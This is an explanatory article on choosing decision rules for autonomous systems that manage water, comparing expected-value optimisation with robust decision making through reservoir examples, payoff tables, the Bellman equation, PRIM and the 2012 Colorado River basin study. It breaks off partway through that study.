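# Robustness over optimality as a design principle for AI systems that manage critical resources

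## The decision an automated water manager faces

An autonomous policy system is software that chooses and carries out resource decisions without a person approving each one. In water management, it might set the monthly release from a reservoir, allocate cuts during a shortage, or control how fast a city pumps its aquifer. It follows a policy, or operating rule, that specifies what to do in each condition, such as how much water to release at each reservoir level. Engineers wrote such policies long before software could run them, and most of what they know about good and bad ones comes from dams with human operators.

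A human operator can decide on the day how far to trust this week's forecast or how much water to keep in reserve for a bad year, but the designers of an autonomous system have to settle these questions in advance, when they write the system's decision rule.

### Forecasts, advisers and autonomous systems

The OECD's definition of AI systems includes software that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. These differ at a dam, where a forecast estimates what the river will do but not what anyone should do about it. Better forecasts don't change how the dam is run until someone changes the rules for releasing water. News Deeply's *Rob Hartman Time to Manage Reservoirs Differently* (2016) reported that most American reservoir rules dated from the 1950s and 1960s and still required operators to release water to keep space free for floods, even when forecasters could see a week without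 storms ahead.

An adviser recommends an action for a person to accept or reject, while an autonomous policy system acts without that approval. The same program can move from one role to the other, because the difference is who makes the final decision, not how capable the software is. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for such a move in managing the leaking pipes of Amman, Jordan, from alerts to recommendations that need approval and then to autonomous control under human oversight. The prototype so far only monitors and advises. In urban drainage, *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) describes a language-model agent limited by design to deciding whether to start pumps early and which ones to start. Once nobody approves each action, any factor missing from the system's rule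 will have no effect on its decisions until someone rewrites the rule.

### How a release rule works

The simplest reservoir policy is called the standard operating policy. Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, describe it in terms of the water available in the current period, which is storage plus expected inflow minus evaporation. If the available water falls short of the delivery target, the operator releases all of it. If it exceeds the target, the operator delivers the target and stores the rest, spilling any excess downstream once the reservoir is full. Planners often use this rule in studies, but *Fill-and-Spill* (2024) notes that operators rarely follow it strictly, because they want to keep some water for an extreme shortage.

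Hedging means holding back water even when there is enough to meet today's target. It makes small shortages more frequent but lowers the risk of large ones. Draper and Lund show that the operator should store water up to the point where one more unit in the reservoir is worth as much as one more unit delivered. In one of their numerical examples, delivering D units brings a benefit of 1,000D − 60D², storing S units is worth 800S − 30S², and the target is 8 units. If 10 units are available, the standard policy delivers 8 and stores 2. The best hedged rule delivers about 4.4 and stores 5.6, because at that point the marginal value of delivery, 1,000 − 120D, equals the marginal value of storage, 800 − 60S.

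That answer depends on the shape of the curves. Hedging would never be worthwhile if every unit of water up to the target were worth the same as the one before, or if every drought lasted a single period and a flood then always filled the reservoir. The answer also depends on the value of stored water, which is an average over possible future inflows, so someone has to supply the probabilities of those inflows.

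### Why water is a good test

Garcia, Ridolfi and Di Baldassarre explain in *The interplay between reservoir storage and operating rules under evolving conditions* that both kinds of rule are feedback controllers. Like a thermostat, they compare a measurement with a goal and respond to the gap. A room with a thermostat warms up within the hour, but water systems give feedback very slowly. The reservoirs on the main stem of the Colorado River can hold about four times the river's average annual flow, so demand can exceed supply for years before anyone goes short. Garcia and colleagues modelled the Colorado and the systems that supply Melbourne and Cape Town. They found that larger storage delays shortages, but that water managers do not consistently use the extra time to adapt. An operator (or a learning program) therefore sees the results of a decision long after making it, mixed with the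 effects of the weather in between.

The users also share the water. The Colorado supplies more than 40 million people across seven American states and Mexico, under statutes, compacts, contracts and court rulings known as the Law of the River. It has no single owner whose preferences a designer could write into the software. A release that suits a farm district this summer may leave a city with less next year, and the district and the city may not agree on how to weigh the benefit against the loss.

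Dams and canals last for decades, and people come to depend on them. After a drought in 1982–83, the Thomson Reservoir raised Melbourne's storage capacity by 250 per cent and was supposed to "drought-proof" the city. Garcia and colleagues cite Melbourne as an example of how new storage can enable higher consumption. The drought of 2001–2009 still brought compulsory water restrictions, and the city turned to desalination and recycling plants.

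Finally, some failures are permanent. An empty reservoir can refill, but an over-pumped aquifer may not, because the water in its fine-grained sediments helps hold the ground up. When pumps remove that water, the pores shrink and the sediments compact. *Land Subsidence*, a guide from the United States Geological Survey, warns that this can permanently reduce how much water the aquifer can store. United Nations University's *World Enters “Era of Global Water Bankruptcy”* (2026) draws its main distinction between water stress, which is high pressure that remains reversible, and water bankruptcy, which combines persistent over-withdrawal with losses that are irreversible or too costly to repair. A controller that causes such a loss cannot learn from the mistake and do better on the same aquifer.

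### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. Under risk, the decision-maker knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations where nobody knows the distribution, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar cases to count. If a river's climate is stable, next year's flow is a matter of risk, since a long gauge record contains many comparable years. Flow over the next fifty years of a warming climate is a matter of uncertainty, because those years will happen only once. Knight added that people facing a single decision tend to turn their opinion into odds anyway, and to feel about those odds as they would about any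 others.

Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, use the term when analysts lack knowledge of at least one of the following, or when the people who share the decision dispute it:

- the models that describe how the parts of the system interact;
- the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in those models;
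- the value of the possible outcomes.

All of these can arise on a single river. Garcia and colleagues cite estimates that attribute between a sixth and a half of the fall in the Colorado's flow after 2000 to higher temperatures, so hydrologists can disagree considerably about how the basin responds to warming. They may also disagree about how likely a severely dry decade is. A farmer and a conservationist who accepted the same model and the same odds could still differ over how much lost harvest a wetland is worth.

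Unlike Knight, Lempert and colleagues count disagreement as well as ignorance as deep uncertainty. If two agencies hold precise but different probabilities and neither can persuade the other, the decision they share is deeply uncertain. The definition also does not require total ignorance. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough enough?* that people can be sure of one part of a model and very unsure of another. For example, engineers may know a reservoir's dimensions to the metre but disagree about how much water will flow into it.

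No sharp line separates the two conditions. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a set of lecture notes for an engineering course, places expert judgement between probabilities estimated from good data and deep uncertainty, with a fuzzy boundary between judgement and deep uncertainty. One of the main disagreements between advocates of different designs is how far to rely on probabilities based on expert judgement.

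### Futures, thresholds and lock-in

Analysts test a policy by running it through simulated futures. Each future is one course of events, such as a sequence of river flows with a starting reservoir level. RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*, a guide produced with the US Bureau of Reclamation (the agency that operates the Colorado River's water supply reservoirs), describes each future as one set of assumptions about everything uncertain. A future has no inherent probability, though an analyst may assign one. A study can include a handful of futures or, as Lempert and colleagues propose, hundreds to millions.

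Most water policies contain thresholds. The general term is "trigger", meaning a value of a monitored quantity at which a stated response must begin. An action threshold starts a response that is fixed in advance and carried out automatically, such as cutting every user's delivery by a tenth when a lake falls below a stated level. A review threshold requires the rule itself to be reconsidered. A district might require a review if average inflow over ten years fell below the figure its engineers had assumed when they wrote the rule.

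Garcia and colleagues explain why reviewing a rule is much harder than running one. An operator needs information about storage, demand and inflow to run a rule. Changing it also requires someone to win attention, money and political support against competing priorities. Because the change may be costly, there is an incentive to wait, and waiting makes the correction larger.

This kind of delay can lead to lock-in, where earlier commitments make it very costly, slow or legally difficult to change course. The commitments may be physical, like a dam, or legal, like the Colorado's basic allocations, which rest on a 1922 compact, a 1928 act of Congress and a 1944 treaty. They may also be the habits of users whose farms and towns have grown up around a steady supply. In 2007 the Colorado basin states agreed on rules for sharing shortages, and in 2019 they added a temporary drought plan. But Garcia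 and colleagues argue that the river needs more than a temporary plan, partly because the allocations exceed its estimated long-term flow.

### Three rules and three futures

In an invented example, a water district with one reservoir is about to install control software and must choose one of three release rules for it to follow. Full delivery meets all current demand for as long as there is water, as in the standard operating policy. The hedged rule holds some water back in ordinary years. The austere rule always keeps deliveries low and so carries a large reserve. The district's analysts simulate each rule in three futures (flows as recorded in the past, drier flows and severely dry flows) and estimate its yearly benefit to the district in millions of dollars.

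| Release rule | Flows as recorded | Drier | Severely dry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full delivery | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Hedged | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Austere | 60 | 60 | 55 |

Full delivery is best if flows stay as recorded, the hedged rule if they are drier, and the austere rule if they are severely dry. Because no rule is best in every future, the choice depends on the criterion the district applies to the table. Doss-Gollin gives his students a similar exercise with three dike heights and three levels of sea rise. Applying six reasonable criteria to the same numbers leads to three different choices of dike height.

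The table contains no probabilities. Every entry assumes that the simulation models the river correctly and that the users agree on what the water is worth, and deep uncertainty puts both assumptions in doubt. A single figure for the whole district doesn't show who bears the loss in a dry year. The real future may resemble none of the three columns.

A system that has to act on such a table can be designed in three broad ways. A system that maximises expected value assigns a probability to each future and follows the rule with the highest probability-weighted average benefit. A system designed for robustness follows a rule that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. A system that adapts by triggers starts with one rule and switches to another when agreed signals appear.

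These designs can be combined. Lempert and colleagues observe that robust strategies are often adaptive in practice, and RAND's guide describes plans that pair early measures with signposts to watch and further measures held in reserve. The district could begin with the hedged rule, because it performs tolerably in all three futures, and switch to the austere rule when storage falls below a trigger level chosen to maximise expected benefit.

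## The case for maximising expected value

Advocates of expected value hold that a controller should follow the rule with the highest probability-weighted average. For a rule a and futures s₁ to sₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1, the expected value is

EV(a) = p₁u(a, s₁) + p₂u(a, s₂) + … + pₙu(a, sₙ)

Here u(a, s) is the utility of following rule a in future s, a number that represents how good the decision-maker considers the result. It may or may not be a sum of money.

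Advocates of maximising expected value treat a probability as a measure of confidence given the evidence so far, and they expect it to change as the evidence does. A water district has to install some release rule, and since no rule is best in every future, choosing one is a bet. Advocates would rather write down the odds so that other people can check and correct them.

### Choosing from the payoff table

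Suppose the water district's analysts give a probability of 0.7 to flows as recorded, 0.2 to drier flows and 0.1 to severely dry flows. The expected value of full delivery is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 0, or $84 million a year. More pessimistic analysts might prefer 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Release rule | Expected value with 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Expected value with 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full delivery | 84 | 61 |
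| Hedged | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Austere | 59.5 | 58.5 |

Full delivery has the higher expected value under the first set of odds, and the hedged rule does under the second. The analysts don't need exact probabilities to choose between the two rules. If they agree on a 0.2 chance of drier flows, full delivery is better as long as the chance of severely dry flows is below about 0.17, and hedging is better above that. Two hydrologists who put the chance of severely dry flows at 0.02 and 0.12 should therefore both choose full delivery, even though their estimates differ by a factor of six.

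The same arithmetic also shows what odds would justify a given choice. The austere rule has the highest expected value only if the probability of severely dry flows is more than 0.75. An official who accepts the dollar figures in the table and still insists on the austere rule is acting as though a severe drought were at least three times as likely as all other outcomes combined. The official may have good reasons, but advocates of expected value would ask the official to state them.

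### Savage's theorem

The best-known defence of this way of choosing comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage didn't assume that anyone knows the probabilities. He began with a person who ranks acts, where an act is anything that leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. For the district, the acts are release rules and the states are futures. He then proposed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable ranking should meet. The main ones are, in plain terms:

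- The person can compare any two acts, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the choice between them depends only on the states where their outcomes differ. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- A better outcome is better in whichever state it occurs.
- Someone who would rather bet on a drought than on a flood for a small prize would also do so for a large one.
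- No outcome is so good or so bad that it settles the choice however unlikely it is.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all of his axioms ranks acts as if they had assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility. The preferences determine a single set of probabilities, and they determine the utilities once a zero point and a unit are chosen, as with a temperature scale. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate, and critics of the approach mostly focus on this limitation.

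The usual argument for the axioms is that people who violate them can end up making dominated choices. An option is dominated if another available option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The simplest example is a circular preference. A district that prefers full delivery to hedging, hedging to austerity, and austerity to full delivery would pay a small fee for each switch and end up with the rule it started with. It would have lost the fees however much water the river carried.

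Breaking the sure-thing principle can lead to losses in a similar way. Suppose a district can hold one of two contracts for emergency water. The northern contract delivers if there is a drought in the north, and the southern contract delivers if there is one in the south. At the start of the year the district prefers the southern contract, but it would prefer the northern one if it knew that the two regions would not both be dry. This breaks the principle because both contracts deliver when both regions are dry, so they differ only when the regions are not both dry.

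If the district starts with the northern contract, it will pay, say, $10,000 to swap it for the southern one. If forecasters then rule out a double drought, it will pay another $10,000 to swap back, leaving it with its original contract and $20,000 less. If they instead announce a double drought, the two contracts are worth the same, and the district has spent $10,000 for nothing. It would have done better in either case by keeping the northern contract.

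A district that looked ahead, or that committed to its first plan, could avoid this loss, so the argument does not prove that everyone must follow the axiom. The argument matters more in practice for an autonomous policy system, which makes a long series of linked decisions with nobody checking for swaps that cancel out.

### Caution inside the calculation

Critics of expected value often object that an average can hide a disaster. In the table, full delivery has the highest expected value under the first set of odds, even though it leaves the district with nothing in a severe drought. Advocates answer that the problem comes from measuring the outcomes in dollars. Equal sums don't have equal utility, because a district's first $50 million of benefit keeps taps running, while the last $50 million may water golf courses.

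A curved utility function can represent this. If utility is the square root of the dollar benefit, each extra million adds less than the one before. With the odds for the river unchanged at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the hedged rule now scores 8.89, full delivery 8.67 and the austere rule 7.71. Hedging wins because the calculation now gives more weight to losses at the bottom of the scale.

Engineers more often add a penalty for shortage. Full delivery has an expected value $4.5 million higher than hedging but a 0.1 probability of complete failure, so an extra penalty of more than $45 million for that failure would make hedging the better rule. Draper and Lund also arrived at hedging by maximising expected benefit, and the release they calculated left more than half of the available water in storage. Someone still has to decide how steep the curve or how heavy the penalty should be, and the people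 who share a river may disagree.

### Decisions that depend on later decisions

The payoff table covers a single decision, but a reservoir operator chooses a release every month, and each release affects the water available for the next. Stochastic dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest expected value over the whole series of decisions by working backwards from the last one.

Suppose a full reservoir holds two units of water, with two seasons left to plan for. Delivering one unit in a season is worth 10, and delivering two is worth 14. Between the seasons, the river brings either nothing or two units, with equal probability.

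The calculation starts with the last season, when there is no reason to save anything. Having no water then is worth 0, one unit is worth 10 and two units are worth 14. Next, for the first season, it adds the immediate benefit of each possible release to the average value of the water that will be there afterwards:

- Releasing both units brings 14 now. The reservoir is then empty or full next season, worth 7 on average, for a total of 21.
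- Releasing one unit brings 10 now. Next season there will be one unit or two, worth 12 on average, for a total of 22.
- Releasing nothing brings 0 now and leaves a full reservoir whatever the river does, for a total of 14.

The best choice is to release one unit and keep the other. If the chance of a dry interval were only 0.3, releasing both would be better, by 23.8 to 22.8. The answer changes at 0.4, and the program finds the change without a separate instruction to be careful.

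The general form of this step is the Bellman equation:

Vₜ(S) = max over R of { B(R) + γ × Σ P(q) × Vₜ₊₁(S + q − R) }

Vₜ(S) is the value of having S units in storage at time t. R is the release, B(R) its immediate benefit, and q the inflow, which has probability P(q). The sum runs over all possible inflows. The next period's storage is S + q − R, up to the reservoir's capacity, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later benefits. The program solves the equation for every storage level in the last period, then in the one before, and so on back to the present. The result is an operating rule that gives the best release for each storage level at each date.

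Besides storage, the program can track what the operators will have learned by each date, such as whether the last twenty years were wetter or drier than expected. The calculation then puts a dollar value on flexibility, since an option to change course is worth having if new information might lead someone to use it. In the payoff table with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a district that could learn the future before choosing would average $90.5 million a year instead of $84 million. It should therefore pay up to $6.5 million a year for the ability to wait and switch. In practice, information is incomplete and often late, so the figure would be lower.

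### Mombasa's dam

Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, applied this method to a proposed dam on the Mwache river near Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models all project warming there, but some project more rainfall and others less. A small dam, holding 80 million cubic metres, would cost $76.5 million and meet the city's reliability target in the current and expected climate. A large dam, holding 120 million, would cost $99.2 million and meet the target in every climate the models project. The third option was a small dam that engineers could raise later. Raising it would bring the total cost above that of the large dam.

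The researchers divided the century into five periods of twenty years. For each period they listed the changes in temperature and rainfall that people might observe, and used Bayesian statistics to work out how each observation would alter the forecast for the next period, giving more weight to the climate models whose projections came closest to it. The updated forecasts supplied the probabilities in the Bellman equation. The program then minimised the expected sum of construction costs and shortage damages, with damages set at $15 for each cubic metre of unmet demand. Its output included, for each period, the combinations of heat and low rainfall at which the city should raise the dam. These thresholds work much like triggers, except that the optimisation chose their values.

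Fletcher and colleagues then ran the resulting policy through 1,000 simulated climates. With future costs discounted at 3 per cent a year, the flexible dam was the best first choice in 90 per cent of the runs, and in about 90 per cent of those the city never needed to raise it. The small dam was cheaper than the large one in about 70 per cent of runs, but shortages made it far more expensive in the rest. The flexible dam kept most of the saving and avoided most of the shortage damage.

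Flexibility was not always worth its price, however. Without discounting, building the large dam at once was the best choice in 80 per cent of runs, because it offered 50 per cent more capacity for 30 per cent more money. In another scenario, demand was twice as high and the city needed a desalination plant as well as the large dam. Desalination plants are easier to build in stages, and a flexible plant was best in more than 80 per cent of runs even without discounting. In *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties*, Fletcher (2018) had found that the value of flexibility also varied across cases in Melbourne, Riyadh and Mombasa. Flexible plans reduced expected cost by 9 to 28 per cent, but how they compared with traditional robust designs depended on the technology, the discount rate and the value people placed on reliable water.

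Fletcher and colleagues also compared the Mombasa dams without using probabilities. They calculated each dam's regret, meaning how much more it would cost than the best dam for a given climate, in one dry, one moderate and one wet climate. The largest regret was $77 million for the small dam, $19 million for the large one and $4 million for the flexible one. In this case the flexible dam, which usually had the lowest expected cost, was also the most robust of the three.

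These results come from simulations, with probabilities based on 21 climate model runs under a single high-emissions scenario. The researchers treated the models as independent, although some share components, and assumed that later models would not widen the range of projections. They also kept the dam's operating rules fixed, but note that adaptive operation would probably reduce the need for extra capacity.

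### Forecasts and the old rule curves

The strongest practical evidence for acting on probabilities comes from a much shorter timescale, the few days before a storm. Many American dams both store water for dry seasons and catch floods. These purposes conflict because only empty space can catch a flood. Each dam's water control manual therefore includes a rule curve, or guide curve, which limits how much water the reservoir may hold at each time of year. Maven's Notebook's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* explains that engineers designed these curves when weather forecasts were poor. The engineers relied instead on water already on the ground and on the usual weather for the season.

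Lake Mendocino in northern California became the standard example of the losses this can cause. In December 2012, as a series of storms was filling the reservoir, the US Army Corps of Engineers released about 25,000 acre-feet (31 million cubic metres) to make room for more. The following months were the driest California had yet recorded, and within a year the lake was a cracked mudflat, as Jenkins (2025) recounts in *California's quest to turn a winter menace into a water supply bonus*. Operators faced criticism for releasing the water, but the San Francisco Chronicle's *This Northern California reservoir has pioneered a way to store more water* (2025) points out that federal rules had left them little choice.

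The Corps and its partners responded with a programme called forecast-informed reservoir operations. Operators may keep water above the old limit when no large storm is forecast, provided they can release it in time if one appears. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026), a presentation on the programme, reports that operators at Lake Mendocino need two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to flow past Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. The forecasts therefore have to be accurate three to five days ahead. They often are on the West Coast, where most big storms are atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air from the Pacific that forecasters can detect in advance.

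The partners first tested the idea on past weather and then at the dam, with temporary permission to depart from the manual. According to UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir*, the trials covered 2019, a fairly wet year, and 2020, the third driest in a 127-year record. In 2020 the reservoir held 19 per cent more water than it otherwise would have, a gain of more than 11,000 acre-feet. The Corps approved a new manual in October 2025 that lets its water managers store up to 11,650 acre-feet in space once reserved for floods. The managers decide each time whether to use that space, so the gains at Lake Mendocino are evidence about people working with forecasts rather than software acting alone.

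Talbot and Yeates estimate that the extra water from three reservoirs between 2020 and 2026 was enough for about 249,500 homes for a year and worth $124.8 million. The research programme had cost $93.4 million by then. Most of the benefit came from Lake Mendocino and neighbouring Lake Sonoma. Talbot and Yeates also show that rainfall forecasts are less reliable in the central and southeastern United States, where more of the heavy rain comes from thunderstorms and tropical weather, so the same approach may achieve less there.

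### Fourteen reservoirs under an optimised rule

In *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing an autonomous policy system. They simulated 14 reservoirs in California's Central Valley under a rule that calculates each day's release without an operator's judgement. Each day the rule takes 40 versions of the inflow forecast for the next 14 days and counts the share in which the reservoir would rise above its limit if nobody released any water. If that share is higher than a tolerance curve allows, the rule calculates the smallest release that would bring the share down to the permitted level. The curve permits no risk for the first few days ahead and more for later days, when there is still time to react. The model also calculates an ordinary release from past practice, current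 storage and the seasonal storage limit, and uses the larger of the two releases.

A search program adjusted this curve and the storage limit at each reservoir to maximise the score from 2013 to 2023. The score was average storage as a fraction of capacity, minus one point for each day a release exceeded the safe maximum. Average storage could add at most one point, so the penalty for a single unsafe day outweighed any possible gain in stored water at that reservoir. This is expected value with a heavy penalty, with the weather of those ten years used in place of probabilities.

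Average storage rose by 8.1 per cent of capacity, or about 1.1 million acre-feet in total. The decade had few large floods, and most of the increase came from the higher storage limits rather than the forecasts. The forecasts made the higher limits safer to use. When Taylor and colleagues raised the limits without forecasts, the reservoirs had to release water at the maximum safe rate more often, whereas with forecasts they could spread the releases over several days. With perfect forecasts, the reservoirs would have stored little more than they did with the real ones.

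The researchers then tested the rules on unseen weather by leaving out one year at a time and fitting the rules to the rest. Eleven of the 14 reservoirs stayed within safe limits. The other three exceeded them on a total of 20 days, nearly all in 2017, when several floods came close together. The heavy penalty could not prevent this because the program had learned to avoid only floods like those in its training years. When Taylor and colleagues lowered the storage limits to allow for larger floods between 1994 and 2013, no reservoir exceeded the safe maximum, and average storage fell by only 4 per cent. CW3E, the weather research centre that helps lead the programme, reports that assessments at other dams now use artificial forecasts to test policies against a wider range of floods.

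Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026) estimates that forecast-informed operation of 20 large reservoirs would add about 315,000 acre-feet a year to California's water supply, worth between $100 million and $200 million, and nearly 500,000 acre-feet in wet years. These are projections, and most of the 20 reservoirs have yet to adopt the method. The average gain would be about 3.5 per cent of the nine million acre-feet of additional supply that California wants by 2040.

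Forecasts a few days ahead are an unusually favourable case for maximising expected value. Forecasters have checked their odds against many storms, so this is close to what Knight called risk. Success at Lake Mendocino is weak evidence that anyone can put useful odds on the climate of 2080.

### How caution becomes lock-in

The old rule at Lake Mendocino was cautious about floods and used no forecasts, but it was very hard to change. The Corps revised the manual in 1986 and 2011, but UC San Diego notes that the flood schedules stayed the same for the dam's first 66 years. According to Maven's Notebook, a lack of funding has kept most such manuals from being meaningfully updated. *Application of forecast-informed reservoir operations at US Army Corps of Engineers dams* (Forbis and Ly, 2025) adds that a manual can be decades old and may not reflect changes in the watershed.

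The Corps did not approve a new manual until nearly 13 years after the 2012 loss had made the problem obvious. A 2024 law now requires the Corps to include forecast-informed operations in manual updates as far as practicable, but Talbot and Yeates expect the preparatory study for a single site to take two to four years. Temporary trials at Lake Sonoma have raised storage by 8 per cent, and Sonoma Water aims to have a new manual there by 2030.

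Advocates of expected value argue from this example that a fixed cautious rule has a forecast built into it. Here the forecast is a 1950s view of when floods come and how little warning they give. The rule guards against one danger by accepting more of another, and because the manual contains no explicit probabilities, better knowledge of the weather doesn't change what operators must do. An optimiser that weighs flood damage and lost water together can update its estimates of both after every storm.

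Supporters of robust design can reply that they wouldn't defend the old curve either, since a rule that empties a reservoir before a drought fails in one of the futures they would test. An optimised rule can also be hard to change. If the Corps had written the highest-scoring storage limits for 2013 to 2023 into its manuals, it would have committed 14 reservoirs to the assumptions of a dry decade, and might not have changed the limits until another bad year.

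## The case for robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) tests policies over many possible futures, finds where they fail and revises them. Lempert and colleagues, who set out the principles of RDM in their 2003 study, start with the plans people are considering and ask what would make each one fail. A conventional planning study starts with a forecast and looks for the plan that does best under it.

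Robust decision making is useful partly because two agencies that disagree about how dry a river will become can still agree on a plan that performs tolerably under both forecasts. If no plan does, they at least learn which disagreements affect the choice and which they can leave unresolved.

Lempert and colleagues also want computers to support people's deliberation rather than replace it. People use RDM to choose and improve a policy, which an autonomous system could then carry out, so RDM is not a control algorithm. The main evidence for RDM comes from people using models to plan for the Colorado River.

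### From framing to revision

The work starts with framing, in which analysts and the people affected by the decision agree on four lists: the uncertainties they can't control, the options open to them, the relationships a model will use to turn options and uncertainties into results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. For the water district, the uncertainties might be river flow and growth in demand. The options are the three release rules, the model is a simulation of the reservoir, and the measures might include yearly benefit and months of rationing.

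The analysts then simulate every option in every future. They choose futures to cover a wide range of conditions with few gaps, including conditions outside the historical record, rather than to match anyone's view of what is likely. This produces a version of the district's payoff table with hundreds or thousands of columns.

The table is too large to read, so the third step is scenario discovery, a search through the results for the conditions under which a policy fails. A useful answer is short enough to discuss in a meeting, for example that full delivery fails when flow drops by a fifth for ten years and demand has grown by a tenth.

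Next, the parties compare the options' weaknesses with their costs. They can reintroduce probabilities here, but only to ask how likely the damaging conditions would have to be before a different option became better.

The last step is to revise the plans. Some changes, which RDM analysts call hedging actions, improve a plan's performance under the conditions that make it fail. For example, the district could sign a contract for emergency water. Other changes, called shaping actions, make those conditions less likely. If demand growth were part of the problem, the district could limit new connections. The analysts run the revised plans again, often with new futures designed to expose new weaknesses, and repeat the cycle until the parties are satisfied or can't think of further changes.

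### Regret and satisficing on the payoff table

RDM needs some way to judge performance without averaging over probabilities. One is regret, the shortfall from the best option in each future, which Fletcher and colleagues used to compare the Mombasa dams. In the water district's table, the best results are 100 if flows stay as recorded, 75 if they are drier and 55 if they are severely dry. Subtracting each rule's benefit from these figures gives its regrets, in millions of dollars a year:

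| Release rule | Flows as recorded | Drier | Severely dry | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full delivery | 0 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Hedged | 15 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Austere | 40 | 15 | 0 | 40 |

A district that wants to minimize its greatest regret will choose the hedged rule. Whatever the probabilities, the hedged rule's expected value can fall short of the best rule's by no more than the probability-weighted average of 15, 0 and 5, which can't exceed 15. With full delivery, the shortfall could be as much as 55. Choosing the hedged rule would cost the district $4.5 million a year under the first set of odds in the previous section, while choosing full delivery would cost it $10.5 million a year under the second.

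The other common approach is satisficing, which judges a policy by whether it meets a stated standard. Suppose the district needs a benefit of at least $50 million a year to keep household taps running. Full delivery meets this standard in two of the three futures, while the hedged and austere rules meet it in all three. The test rules out full delivery but leaves the other two rules tied, and the district could break the tie by comparing their regrets.

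The result depends on where the district sets the standard. At $55 million, only the austere rule passes in every future, so a $5 million change in the standard would eliminate the rule that does best on regret. Measures of robustness can also conflict in other ways, and choosing among them is a judgement about what the users value.

### How PRIM finds the conditions for failure

Analysts often use the patient rule induction method (PRIM) for scenario discovery. Friedman and Fisher published the algorithm in "Bump Hunting in High-Dimensional Data" (1999). It searches for a box, meaning a range of values for each of one or more uncertain quantities, in which failures are unusually common.

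Suppose the district simulates full delivery in 100 futures that differ in river flow and demand, and the rule fails in 30 of them. PRIM begins with a box that contains all 100 futures. It considers cutting a thin slice, say a tenth of the futures, from each side of the box in turn:

| Futures the cut would remove | Failures among them | Failures left in the box |
|---|---:|---:|
| The ten wettest | 0 | 30 of 90 (33%) |
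| The ten driest | 9 | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| The ten with lowest demand | 2 | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| The ten with highest demand | 6 | 24 of 90 (27%) |

PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures, so it removes the ten wettest futures. It then repeats the process on the four sides of the smaller box until the box is too small to be useful. After ten cuts, 35 futures might remain, of which 28 are failures. The sides of the box then give the description the analysts wanted, such as flow below one value and demand above another.

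Analysts judge a box by two percentages. Density is the share of futures in the box that fail, here 28 out of 35, or 80 per cent. Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains, here 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent. Further cuts might leave 20 futures in the box, 19 of which fail, which would raise density to 95 per cent but reduce coverage to 63 per cent. PRIM produces the sequence of boxes, and a person chooses the one with the best compromise between density and coverage.

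PRIM is "patient" because each cut removes only a small share of the data. A poor early cut does little harm, since many more will follow. An algorithm that halved the data each time would run out of futures after a few steps. When the cutting stops, PRIM tries moving each side of the box back outwards and keeps the change if the proportion of failures rises. It can also set aside the futures in the first box and search the rest for another, in case the policy fails for more than one reason.

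PRIM can only find conditions among the quantities that the analysts varied. If they had kept demand the same in all 100 futures, PRIM could not have identified demand growth as a cause of failure, however important it was.

### The 2012 study of the Colorado basin

In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven Colorado River basin states began to study whether the river would have enough water to meet obligations up to 2060. RAND piloted robust decision making, and the agency then used it to organise the study's search for vulnerabilities and remedies. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) dates the agency's interest in such methods to this work. The agency published its *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* in 2012, and Groves and colleagues at RAND followed with *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River*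 in 2013.

The analysts combined 1,959 flow sequences with six projections of demand and two assumptions about reservoir operation to make 23,508 possible futures. Some of the flows came from the historical record, some from reconstructions of the distant past and others from climate models. They then used a monthly simulation of 12 reservoirs to test the existing rules against two main goals. The Upper Basin had to pass on at least 7.5 million acre-feet (about 9.25 cubic kilometres) a year to the Lower Basin, averaged over ten years, and Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

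Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Both had happened before, so the planners named this condition Low Historical Supply. Among the climate projections, it corresponded to warming of at least 2°F with precipitation below 105 per cent of the historical average, so warming could cause a failure even if slightly more rain and snow fell than in the past. The Upper Basin's goal was at risk under drier conditions, which the planners called Declining Supply. These conditions appeared only in projections of the future.

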